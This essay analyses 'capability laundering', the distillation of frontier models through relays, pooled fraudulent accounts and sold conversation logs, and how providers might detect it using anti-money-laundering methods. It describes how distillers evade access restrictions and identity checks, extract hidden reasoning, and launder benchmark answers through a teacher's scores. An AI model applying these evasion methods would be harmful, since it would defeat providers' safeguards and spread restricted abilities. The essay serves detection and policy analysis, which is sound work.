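# Detecting capability laundering through distillation and intermediary models

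## What capability laundering is, and what money laundering has to do with it

Capability laundering means passing an AI model's restricted abilities, or its developer's proprietary outputs, through intermediaries until an outsider can no longer tell where they came from. The intermediaries can be resellers of access, sellers of training data, or other AI models. The name comes from money laundering, as do two ideas that may help detect it. One is layering, the stage in which launderers send funds through many transactions to hide the source. The other is beneficial ownership, which means a human being's ultimate ownership or control of an account or company, whatever name is on the paperwork.

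Governments took up the subject in 2026. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American models, partly through relays. A relay is a service that forwards customers' requests to a model through its own accounts. In China it is called a "transfer station".

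### Distillation

Capability laundering relies on distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, dates the method to 2015, when Google researchers developed it for image and speech recognition.

To distil a language model, a developer typically writes many thousands of prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the teacher. The developer saves each prompt with the teacher's answer, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. The student works through each stored answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. When it gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote, the training program adjusts the student's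 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more likely. After enough answers, the student starts to solve problems that were not in the collection, without anyone copying or changing the teacher's weights.

A teacher can also contribute without supplying any text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers who use a stronger model to filter a training set or grade a student's attempts. A grade adds none of the teacher's prose to the student's training data, which makes the teacher's contribution harder to detect with methods that look for traces in text.

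Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that it is hard to measure from outside how much a student gains. According to CNAS, a clean measurement would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the baseline model nor the data, and isolating the effect at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner thinks distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but cannot copy a model wholesale. In April 2026, Toner found the public evidence unclear on how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. Five months later, the three agencies called it the core of those companies' AI strategy.

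Most distillation is unremarkable. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash series, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, did the same with its premium model. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Academics distil commercial models too, and Toner reports that people in the field largely see this as legitimate as long as it doesn't lead to a competing product.

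### When it becomes illicit

Even the companies that complain most about distillation accept the technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of such attacks on its Claude models, calls distillation widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects that the laboratories got Claude's answers by using fraudulent accounts, breaking the terms of service, and getting around a regional restriction, since it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

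*DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, holds that a provider cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic published a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, and any bank or marketing department might send the same prompt. It looked suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts. So whether an exchange is illicit depends mostly on facts outside it, such as who sent the request, under what agreement, and what they did with the answer.

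Definitions of illicit distillation differ in scope. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, with "adversarial distillation", which often involves covert access and a breach of terms. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for distillation that serves a foreign adversary. Its definition would exclude an American start-up that opened false accounts and trained a rival model on the answers, though the provider would face the same detection problem.

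The legal ground is softer than the word "laundering" suggests. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if copyright does not protect AI outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese ones train on American outputs. Toner describes the breach as a contractual violation. Money launderers hide the proceeds of crime, whereas a chain of models may hide nothing worse than a broken contract. (False identities make for a stronger case.)

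Laundering requires that somebody hide the source, so breaching the terms of service is not enough by itself. *DistillGuard* names Stanford Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as early student models that acquired substantial abilities from proprietary models' outputs. These were public, open-source projects, whether or not they breached the terms.

### What there is to launder

Such a chain can pass on both proprietary outputs and restricted abilities. Proprietary outputs are the teacher's answers, which a provider sells on condition that buyers do not train competitors on them. If buyers break that condition, the provider suffers a commercial loss. Restricted abilities are skills, such as offensive hacking or weapons-related biology, that a provider withholds or guards because people could use them to harm third parties.

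Violating a developer's proprietary claims and passing on a restricted ability often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A company could breach a contract by training a chatbot on another firm's customer-service replies, yet pass on no ability that anyone restricts. A dangerous skill could also pass from a model whose licence permits distillation, leaving no proprietary claim to enforce. Restricted ability can also pass through outputs that look harmless individually, and *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) uses "capability laundering" in that narrower sense.

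The worry about restricted abilities rests on the claim that a distilled model loses its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic expects this, and Frontier Model Forum holds that a distilled model keeps strong coding ability while learning little of its teacher's safety training. The claim is plausible, since a developer who collects answers to programming problems collects very few refusals. But both organisations speak for companies that lose business to distillation, and neither reports testing the claim.

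### Placement, layering, integration

*Money-laundering* (2018), a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), divides money laundering into three stages. Placement moves the funds away from direct association with the crime and into the financial system. Layering disguises the trail. Integration returns the money to the criminal from what looks like a legitimate source.

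Suppose a drug trafficker has a suitcase of cash. In the first stage, placement, couriers called "money mules" deposit it in their own bank accounts in small amounts. In the second, layering, the money moves to a shell company as payment for invented services, then through other companies abroad. In the third, integration, the last company buys a restaurant, and the trafficker draws an income from it. The stages can overlap. UNODC treats the couriers' deposits and the payment to the shell company as a single step that combines placement and layering, and notes that real cases may skip or repeat a stage.

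A chain of models can have the same shape. Take an invented one:

T → relay → D → S1 → S2 → P

A company sells access to a teacher model, T, under terms that forbid buyers to train competing models on T's answers. A relay holds accounts with that company and forwards other people's prompts to T. A data seller acquires a collection of these prompts and answers and sells it as dataset D without mentioning T. One developer trains a student model, S1, on D, and a second developer trains another student, S2, on S1's outputs. Another company builds product P, say a coding assistant, on S2 and sells it to the public. A hop is any step in which outputs or weights pass to a new holder or a new model.

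The middle of this chain is plausible. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while the purchase of third-party conversations remains hard to catch. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models, which is the step from S1 to S2.

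In this mapping, placement is the stage where the relay obtains answers from T. Layering covers the sale of D and the training of S1 and S2, and integration is the release of P as an ordinary product. According to UNODC's module, launderers run the greatest risk of discovery at placement, because large cash deposits raise suspicion. Something similar is true of capability laundering, because T's provider handles the original queries and may never see anything that happens later.

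The mapping is imperfect. A trafficker commits the crime first and launders the proceeds afterwards, whereas the relay's acquisition of T's answers is both the original wrong and the placement. The UN convention against organised crime makes laundering an offence when a person acts intentionally and knows that the property is the proceeds of crime, but the developer of S2 may not know that T exists. Unlike money, capability is copied rather than moved, so T's provider still has everything it started with.

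Researchers have already built a small version of the analogy and measured it. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, wanted to show how developers could cheat on benchmarks, the standard tests by which they compare models. For placement they trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA, a set of hard science questions that is off limits for training. For layering they distilled that teacher into a student using MedMCQA, a legitimate set of medical exam questions. The student trained to reduce the quantity

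L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

where L_hard is the student's error against MedMCQA's own correct answers, L_soft is the distance between the student's numerical scores and the teacher's, and α sets how much the teacher counts. For integration they tested the student on GPQA. A tiny language model that scored 25.76 percent after ordinary training on MedMCQA, about what guessing would give, scored 73.94 percent after distillation. It had never seen a GPQA question. With α at only 0.1 a student still reached 48.5 percent.

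Anyone who inspected the questions and answers in that training set would have found nothing wrong, because the illicit knowledge came in through the teacher's scores. An outsider who distils a commercial model generally sees only its answers, not such scores, which is the main reason for caution in applying the result to those models. Mansurov and colleagues add that a researcher could do this by accident, by choosing a teacher without knowing what it had trained on.

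### Who is behind the account

A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account, regardless of who is named as its holder. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, and the definition uses it so that the search for an owner doesn't end at another company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has added definitions of "nominator" and "nominee shareholder or director" to its standards. The definitions deal with people who lend their names to somebody else's holding.

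In the invented chain, the accounts at T may be in the names of people who have never written a prompt, while the relay's operator controls them. The operator may be working for the developer of S1 or selling to anyone who pays. The owner of P profits without having controlled any account, so the people who control the accounts and the people who benefit can be different. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, compares distillation with the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries across borders to escape restrictions and foreign investment makes beneficial ownership hard to trace.

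### Three questions, and how sure an answer can be

A detector can try to establish which accounts queried T and who is behind them, where the dataset D came from, or what S1, S2 and whatever model runs inside P descend from. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, the training questions used for the laundered student of Mansurov and colleagues were legitimate, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem with its teacher.

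Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, similarly distinguish between who publishes a model, where its data came from, and which earlier models its weights derive from. Their example is Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA. Some Nemotron models use NVIDIA's own weights, some descend from Meta's Llama, and some descend from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A buyer could not learn this from the publisher's name. The paper's rules count formal distillation as descent but exclude training on synthetic data alone, so S1, which learned from purchased text, might have no recognised link to T. Detecting laundering requires a wider notion of lineage that includes the model outputs used in training as well as weights.

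Answers to the third question are usually statistical. Chang and colleagues used fingerprints, measurable traits of a finished model that link it to another, to find the 100 nearest relatives of each of 46 Nemotron models in a large catalogue. On average, Qwen models made up 28.1 percent of the relatives of Nemotron models with documented Qwen weights, 20.4 percent for those with NVIDIA's own weights, and 3.9 percent for those with Llama weights. The statistical question is whether chance could have produced that order.

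Researchers answer this kind of question with a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real connection. To calculate it, Chang and colleagues kept the 46 percentages fixed, shuffled the ancestry labels among them 100,000 times, and counted the shuffles, r, that gave an ordering at least as strong as the real one. The p-value, (r + 1) / 100,001, came to 0.00002, so r was 1.

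Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But a p-value of 0.00002 does not mean there is a 0.002 percent chance that the models are unrelated, and it describes a pattern across 46 models, not any individual model. It also doesn't rule out causes other than descent, since shared training data or a shared design can make two models alike. For this reason, Chang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as evidence rather than proof.

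The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or models that a test wrongly flags. If an investigator flags every model whose p-value falls below 0.01, about one innocent model in a hundred will be wrongly flagged, provided the test's assumptions hold. Comparing one innocent model with 184 possible teachers at that threshold would produce nearly two false matches on average.

False positives are a bigger problem when testing accounts, because distillers are rare. If a provider has a million accounts and 500 belong to distillers, a test that catches 90 percent of distillers with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag 450 distillers and 9,995 innocent customers. More than 95 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. For even half of them to belong to distillers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045 percent. Toner warned the Senate that many of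 the measures companies might take against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use.

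## How outputs travel through relays, account pools and data sellers

In the invented chain, a relay obtained T's answers and a data seller passed them on. The real market has more participants, most of whom have no interest in training a model. The most detailed public description is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026), which reconstructs the trade from public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. It focuses on Claude, which is popular with Chinese programmers and which Anthropic goes to unusual lengths to keep out of China.

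### Accounts, relays and resellers

The chain starts with accounts. Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching address, and since April 2026 it has also asked some of them for a photo ID and a live selfie. Suppliers sell what buyers need to pass these checks. Some register or acquire accounts in bulk, others provide phone numbers or cards, and agents travel to poorer countries to recruit people who will verify their identity in person.

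The relay's operator pools these accounts and spreads customers' requests across them. Customers pay in yuan, through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees an account that appears to belong to someone abroad and learns nothing about the person who wrote the prompt. When Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it with another.

The relay's customers include individual programmers, companies, and developers who build Claude into their apps. Some are resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it for the public, so a request may pass through several businesses before it reaches Anthropic. The trade is barely hidden, and *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes roughly six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Relays generally break China's own rules on registering AI services,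 but according to Qian the small ones mostly go unpunished.

Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. If Anthropic shuts down a relay, the account suppliers and customers remain, and someone can set up a replacement within hours.

Qian thinks that Anthropic and the White House were wrong to describe relays as something Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. Unlike the layers in money laundering, which are meant to conceal, the layers in this market exist mostly because different businesses specialise in different jobs. A distiller who buys through them like any other customer is concealed as a by-product.

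### Where the money comes from

Relays usually charge about one yuan, or 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Some charge 10 percent of the official price or less. Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning the operator earns money from the same request in three ways.

One way operators make money is by reselling access that costs them little, such as promotional credits, discounted accounts, other people's unused quotas, and flat-rate subscriptions split among several customers. Suppose a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 at the metered rate. An operator who sells all of it at 10 percent of the metered rate takes in $200 and breaks even. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how large a share they make up.

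Operators can also cheat their customers, by inflating the number of tokens they use or by secretly answering with a cheaper model.

The operator's remaining source of income is selling logs. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, and the operator can keep a copy. When a programmer uses Claude as a coding assistant, the log may contain the task, the relevant files, Claude's attempts and the solution the programmer accepted. The paying customer has then already picked out the good answers, which a distiller who invents prompts would have to do themselves.

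Qian reports that several Chinese developers say cheap access serves only to attract customers and the real profit comes from the logs, but warns that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom. The low prices are weak evidence of log sales, since stolen cards and substituted models could also explain them.

### From stored logs to student models

Some of the data is public. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, Qian found several datasets of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 with no clear source for the outputs. The uploaders name the teacher model, so more is known about the origin of these datasets than about that of the invented dataset D. But a downloader still cannot tell who queried Claude, through which accounts, or whether the people who wrote the prompts agreed. The label may also be wrong, because a relay that secretly uses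 a cheaper model will record that model's answers as Claude's.

Four months after Qian's study, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave an example of the kind of sale Qian could not confirm. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and used them in its distillation. Intermediaries that gave people access to Claude had logged their conversations and sold them. If Anthropic is right, the trade in logs has at least one sizeable buyer, but one provider's account of one buyer doesn't show how common such sales are.

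Anthropic also says that MiniMax, another of the accused companies, built a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges for training. The inference is reasonable, though a company could also run such a relay simply to profit from reselling American models.

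Some laboratories could use requests from their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests for its Kimi models to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. These requests included live login credentials from several major Chinese companies, which an engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise had shared with what looked like a Chinese model. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model, then replayed their saved conversations through Claude to make training data.

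In these cases the student model's developer acts as the relay. The prompts come from people doing ordinary tasks, so they resemble ordinary use more closely than prompts a distiller writes in bulk.

Several parties can also share a pool of accounts, so identifying the pool does not identify who asked for a given answer. Anthropic traced Alibaba's traffic to two main pools and found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic had described a single relay network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

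### Counting relays and exchanges

Outsiders can count relays without seeing what passes through them. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that Team Cymru, an internet security company, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000. Team Cymru counted servers rather than businesses, and one operator may run many servers. Qian notes that some programmers build private relays to keep their data away from commercial ones.

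The servers in the first count were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, but about 99.5 percent ran one of two free programs from the same developer. The page for the newer program lists 26 commercial sponsors, which together cover Qian's supply chain. Fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, seven sell internet connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell accounts.

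Over eight days, Team Cymru also measured seventeen relays sending about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and receiving about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that this much outgoing data could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But coding assistants often resend the conversation and relevant files with each request, so ordinary programming can produce equally lopsided traffic. The researchers could not read the prompts or answers and did not claim to have confirmed distillation.

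Providers can read them, and only Anthropic has published detailed counts. Its three sets of figures count exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's response. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the middle set, on Alibaba, went to US senators in June.

| Disclosure in 2026 | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
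| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
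| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the one disclosed in June used almost 25,000. The June campaign averaged roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer with a coding assistant could easily reach. Alibaba's campaign was much more conspicuous at its peak, when a little over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each.

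SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 companion to a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. That total covers only the February and June disclosures, not the September figures, so it was already out of date when published. Adding all the disclosed figures together would not give a reliable total either, because the two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June.

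SCSP labels the numbers as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. In February Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The figures also leave out part of the trade. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime, and a conversation that a vendor later sold would have looked to Anthropic like an ordinary customer request.

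### The joint advisory

The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. It adds that the Chinese government probably knew. Besides relays, the companies used cloud providers and services that combine many models, and they bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

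All of the six companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. This overlap is weaker confirmation than independent findings would be, because Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities, and the agencies may be repeating some of it.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the teacher models and the skills each company took, but they give no account numbers, query numbers or traffic samples for either company. They may have secret evidence, but readers have only the lists, which have problems.

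The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and the first version of R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only members of the GPT-4 family existed by then. The four Claude models, both Gemini models, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out later.

DeepSeek continued to update both models during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions. That would explain most of the list, but not GPT-5, released in August 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. Both appeared after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place. Perhaps an editor merged several campaigns into one list. A claim about lineage requires evidence of which teacher contributed to which version, and the list doesn't provide it.

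Moonshot's list is odd in a different way because it includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence for anyone to download and build on. Moonshot may well have learned from it, but would not have needed a relay or a false account to do so.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot said at the time that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

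K3 also ranked above Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information, a technology news site, that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking is evidence that K3 does not merely imitate Fable, but Moonshot may still have used Fable's outputs, since a student model can learn from several teacher models and then improve through further training.

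K3 followed Fable 5 quickly, which limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable's outputs but does not rule it out. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months, so a recent teacher could have contributed only to the later stages. However, developers typically use distilled answers in those stages, and a laboratory that already has a collection system can change teachers fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

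Anthropic's account gives the agencies little support on this point. Its September report describes Moonshot's campaign from May to July, the months around K3's release, and says that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day sample went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. It does not mention Fable in connection with Moonshot. It names Zhipu as the company that tried to distil Fable, and says Zhipu gave up on distilling its hacking abilities because of the safeguards. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller without Anthropic linking them to Moonshot. That would reconcile the two accounts, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies say it happened.

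Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Alibaba denial that SCSP mentions concerns a separate allegation about chip supply.

The blogger thezvi takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, arguing that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly helped K3 but is far from the full explanation. In thezvi's view, K3's practical performance is roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. This seems the most defensible reading, although the part about Fable is still a guess.

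### How much distillation adds

The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't show that distillation is the core of these companies' development, although the agencies infer that it is. Thezvi points out that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little, and at relay prices a small benefit may be worth the cost.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues that the benefit of training on another model's outputs is shrinking. *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand, July 2026) discusses the two main ways developers now refine a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns from stored answers, and a teacher's transcripts are ideal material. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Lambert thinks a million transcripts from Claude or GPT would once have brought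 a laboratory much closer to the frontier. Now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, he thinks the transcripts mainly give the student a head start of perhaps a few months in a particular field.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, takes the opposite view that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts. Having Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and probably too slow, and might work no better than a grader built for the task.

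Anthropic's disclosures support each of them in part. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, but all of DeepSeek's detected traffic came to about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 percent of a run of 20 million attempts. The September figures make cost and volume look less prohibitive. Alibaba alone made 151 million exchanges in three months, though Anthropic describes its campaign as collecting Claude's reasoning for supervised fine-tuning. Access at a tenth of the official price also weakens the argument about cost, but Lambert's point about speed still holds.

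Lambert also argues from published research that a stronger teacher does not reliably produce a better student. He says the best open dataset for this kind of fine-tuning uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old reasoning model, and that many people have failed to improve on it by switching to a stronger teacher. He says he does not know whether Claude's reasoning would make the Allen Institute's Olmo smarter.

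Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can give a "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with software tools), using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic can query Claude as much as it likes and could train the same student model with and without Claude's answers, a comparison outsiders cannot make. But its report gives no scores, student models or sample sizes, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

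Comparing the accused companies doesn't settle the matter. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) observed in July that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February disclosure but was still among China's strongest developers. Two months later, Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in a fortnight, about 80 times the earlier total. DeepSeek may also have trained on outputs from models other than Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

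The gap between American and Chinese models does not closely track the reported campaigns either. By SCSP's approximate figures, it fell from 26 points on the Epoch index in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say several companies were distilling heavily that year. The scores for Fable 5 and K3 put the gap at 5 points. SCSP accepts that such data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. A widening gap could also mean that American developers sped up while distillation kept their competitors from falling further behind.

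Even less is known about restricted abilities. In February Anthropic only predicted that distillation would spread them. In September it reported finding that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a model trained on a relay's log of ordinary programming work could pick up dangerous abilities too. Anthropic did not publish that experiment in the report either. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether models that anyone can already download would provide the same help.

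## Detecting layering in accounts, payments and traffic

Banks have spent decades looking for schemes in which each transaction seems ordinary and only the pattern reveals the laundering. A model provider can apply much of their procedure to a pool of accounts, but part of it stops working when a relay is between the provider and whoever writes the prompts.

### How banks find layering

A bank starts from typologies, which are descriptions of laundering schemes that regulators and police compile from past cases. One typology might describe a company account that receives payments from many unrelated people, sends almost all the money abroad within two days, and never pays rent or wages.

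The bank turns typologies into rules for its transaction monitoring software. A rule might raise an alert when an account passes on more than 90 percent of its incoming money within 48 hours. The software also compares customers with their own history and with similar businesses, so it will flag a bakery that normally takes in $20,000 a month but suddenly receives $400,000.

An analyst then looks for links between that account and others, such as a director, phone number, or login computer shared by two companies. These links can expose couriers like those in the drug trafficker's scheme. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so ten couriers might deposit $9,000 each to avoid a report, but the analyst can trace all ten deposits to the same company.

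If the analyst can't find an innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the government. American banks generally have 30 days to file it, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, because investigators with wider powers take over.

Layering usually involves several banks, and each sees only its own part. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act therefore lets American banks tell each other about suspected laundering and protects them from liability for doing so.

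### What a model provider can see

A model provider can log the account, time, network address, model and number of tokens for each request, and it also has the customer's registration and payment details. It can usually read the whole exchange too, unless a business customer's contract forbids it. A bank that processes a $5,000 payment for "consulting", by contrast, can't see whether any consulting took place.

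The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI includes something like a first typology for distillation. The agencies tell providers to monitor subscribers' usage relative to what they pay for, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic volumes normally seen from a large company. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

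An account that runs near its limit day and night may serve several people, but a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight can also use up a subscription. A new account that starts at full volume may belong to an operator replacing a banned one, since new customers tend to experiment before they rely on a model. It may also belong to a company that is switching from a competitor. As more people hand long jobs to agents, heavy use becomes weaker evidence of layering.

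The prompts are better evidence. Anthropic describes the typical distillation campaign as a huge volume of requests in a few areas, with highly repetitive structures and content that is valuable for training. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since an insurer might put 50,000 claims through one template. Unlike the insurer's prompts, a distiller's contain programming tasks or other problems from which a model could learn a general skill.

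Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort traffic into categories, to find such patterns, including prompts that try to get Claude to write out its reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts sent many of these prompts, along with requests to rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Few ordinary customers need such rewrites in bulk, so these requests are a more specific clue than volume.

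An OpenAI experiment suggests why distillers want a model's full reasoning. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of a November OpenAI report, describes two student models built on the same base model. One trained on a teacher's full reasoning, and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The student trained on full reasoning generally did much better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Both students trained on distilled data, so the comparison doesn't show how much either gained over a model trained without a teacher.

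Researchers who test models are probably the hardest innocent customers to tell apart from distillers, because they also send thousands of difficult problems and ask for step-by-step answers.

### Linking accounts to one operator

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were splitting one workload. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

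Anthropic did not explain in February how it combines these clues. A common method in fraud detection is to treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share something unusual, such as a payment card. The less likely strangers are to share that trait, the more weight the line gets. A shared card gets a lot of weight, while a shared network address may get almost none if it belongs to a university. Accounts joined by heavy enough lines form a group, which the provider scores as one actor.

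Even rare coincidences can link many unrelated accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a hundred million would still link 5,000 pairs of strangers. Errors also spread when links are chained together. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, A and C end up in the same group even if they are unrelated.

According to 新智元, OpenAI bans such groups all at once, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the rate rose sharply in the summer of 2026. 新智元 warns that one exposed account can get every connected account banned. The number of bans is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many of the banned users were innocent.

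Finding a group of linked accounts does not identify who runs it. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because AI companies release models so often that many campaigns would precede some company's launch. It is more useful when combined with the metadata and infrastructure that Anthropic says also pointed to MiniMax.

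OpenAI gives less support for one of its attributions. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a coordinated effort, starting in early July, to extract reasoning that is normally hidden in OpenAI's models. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link. A provider can have good evidence that accounts are coordinated but much weaker evidence of which company is behind them.

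### Why most flags are wrong

In the earlier example of a million accounts, innocent customers far outnumbered distillers among the flagged accounts, and they still do if the number of accounts feeding distillation doubles to 1,000. A detector that catches 90 percent of those accounts, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, flags 900 of them and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

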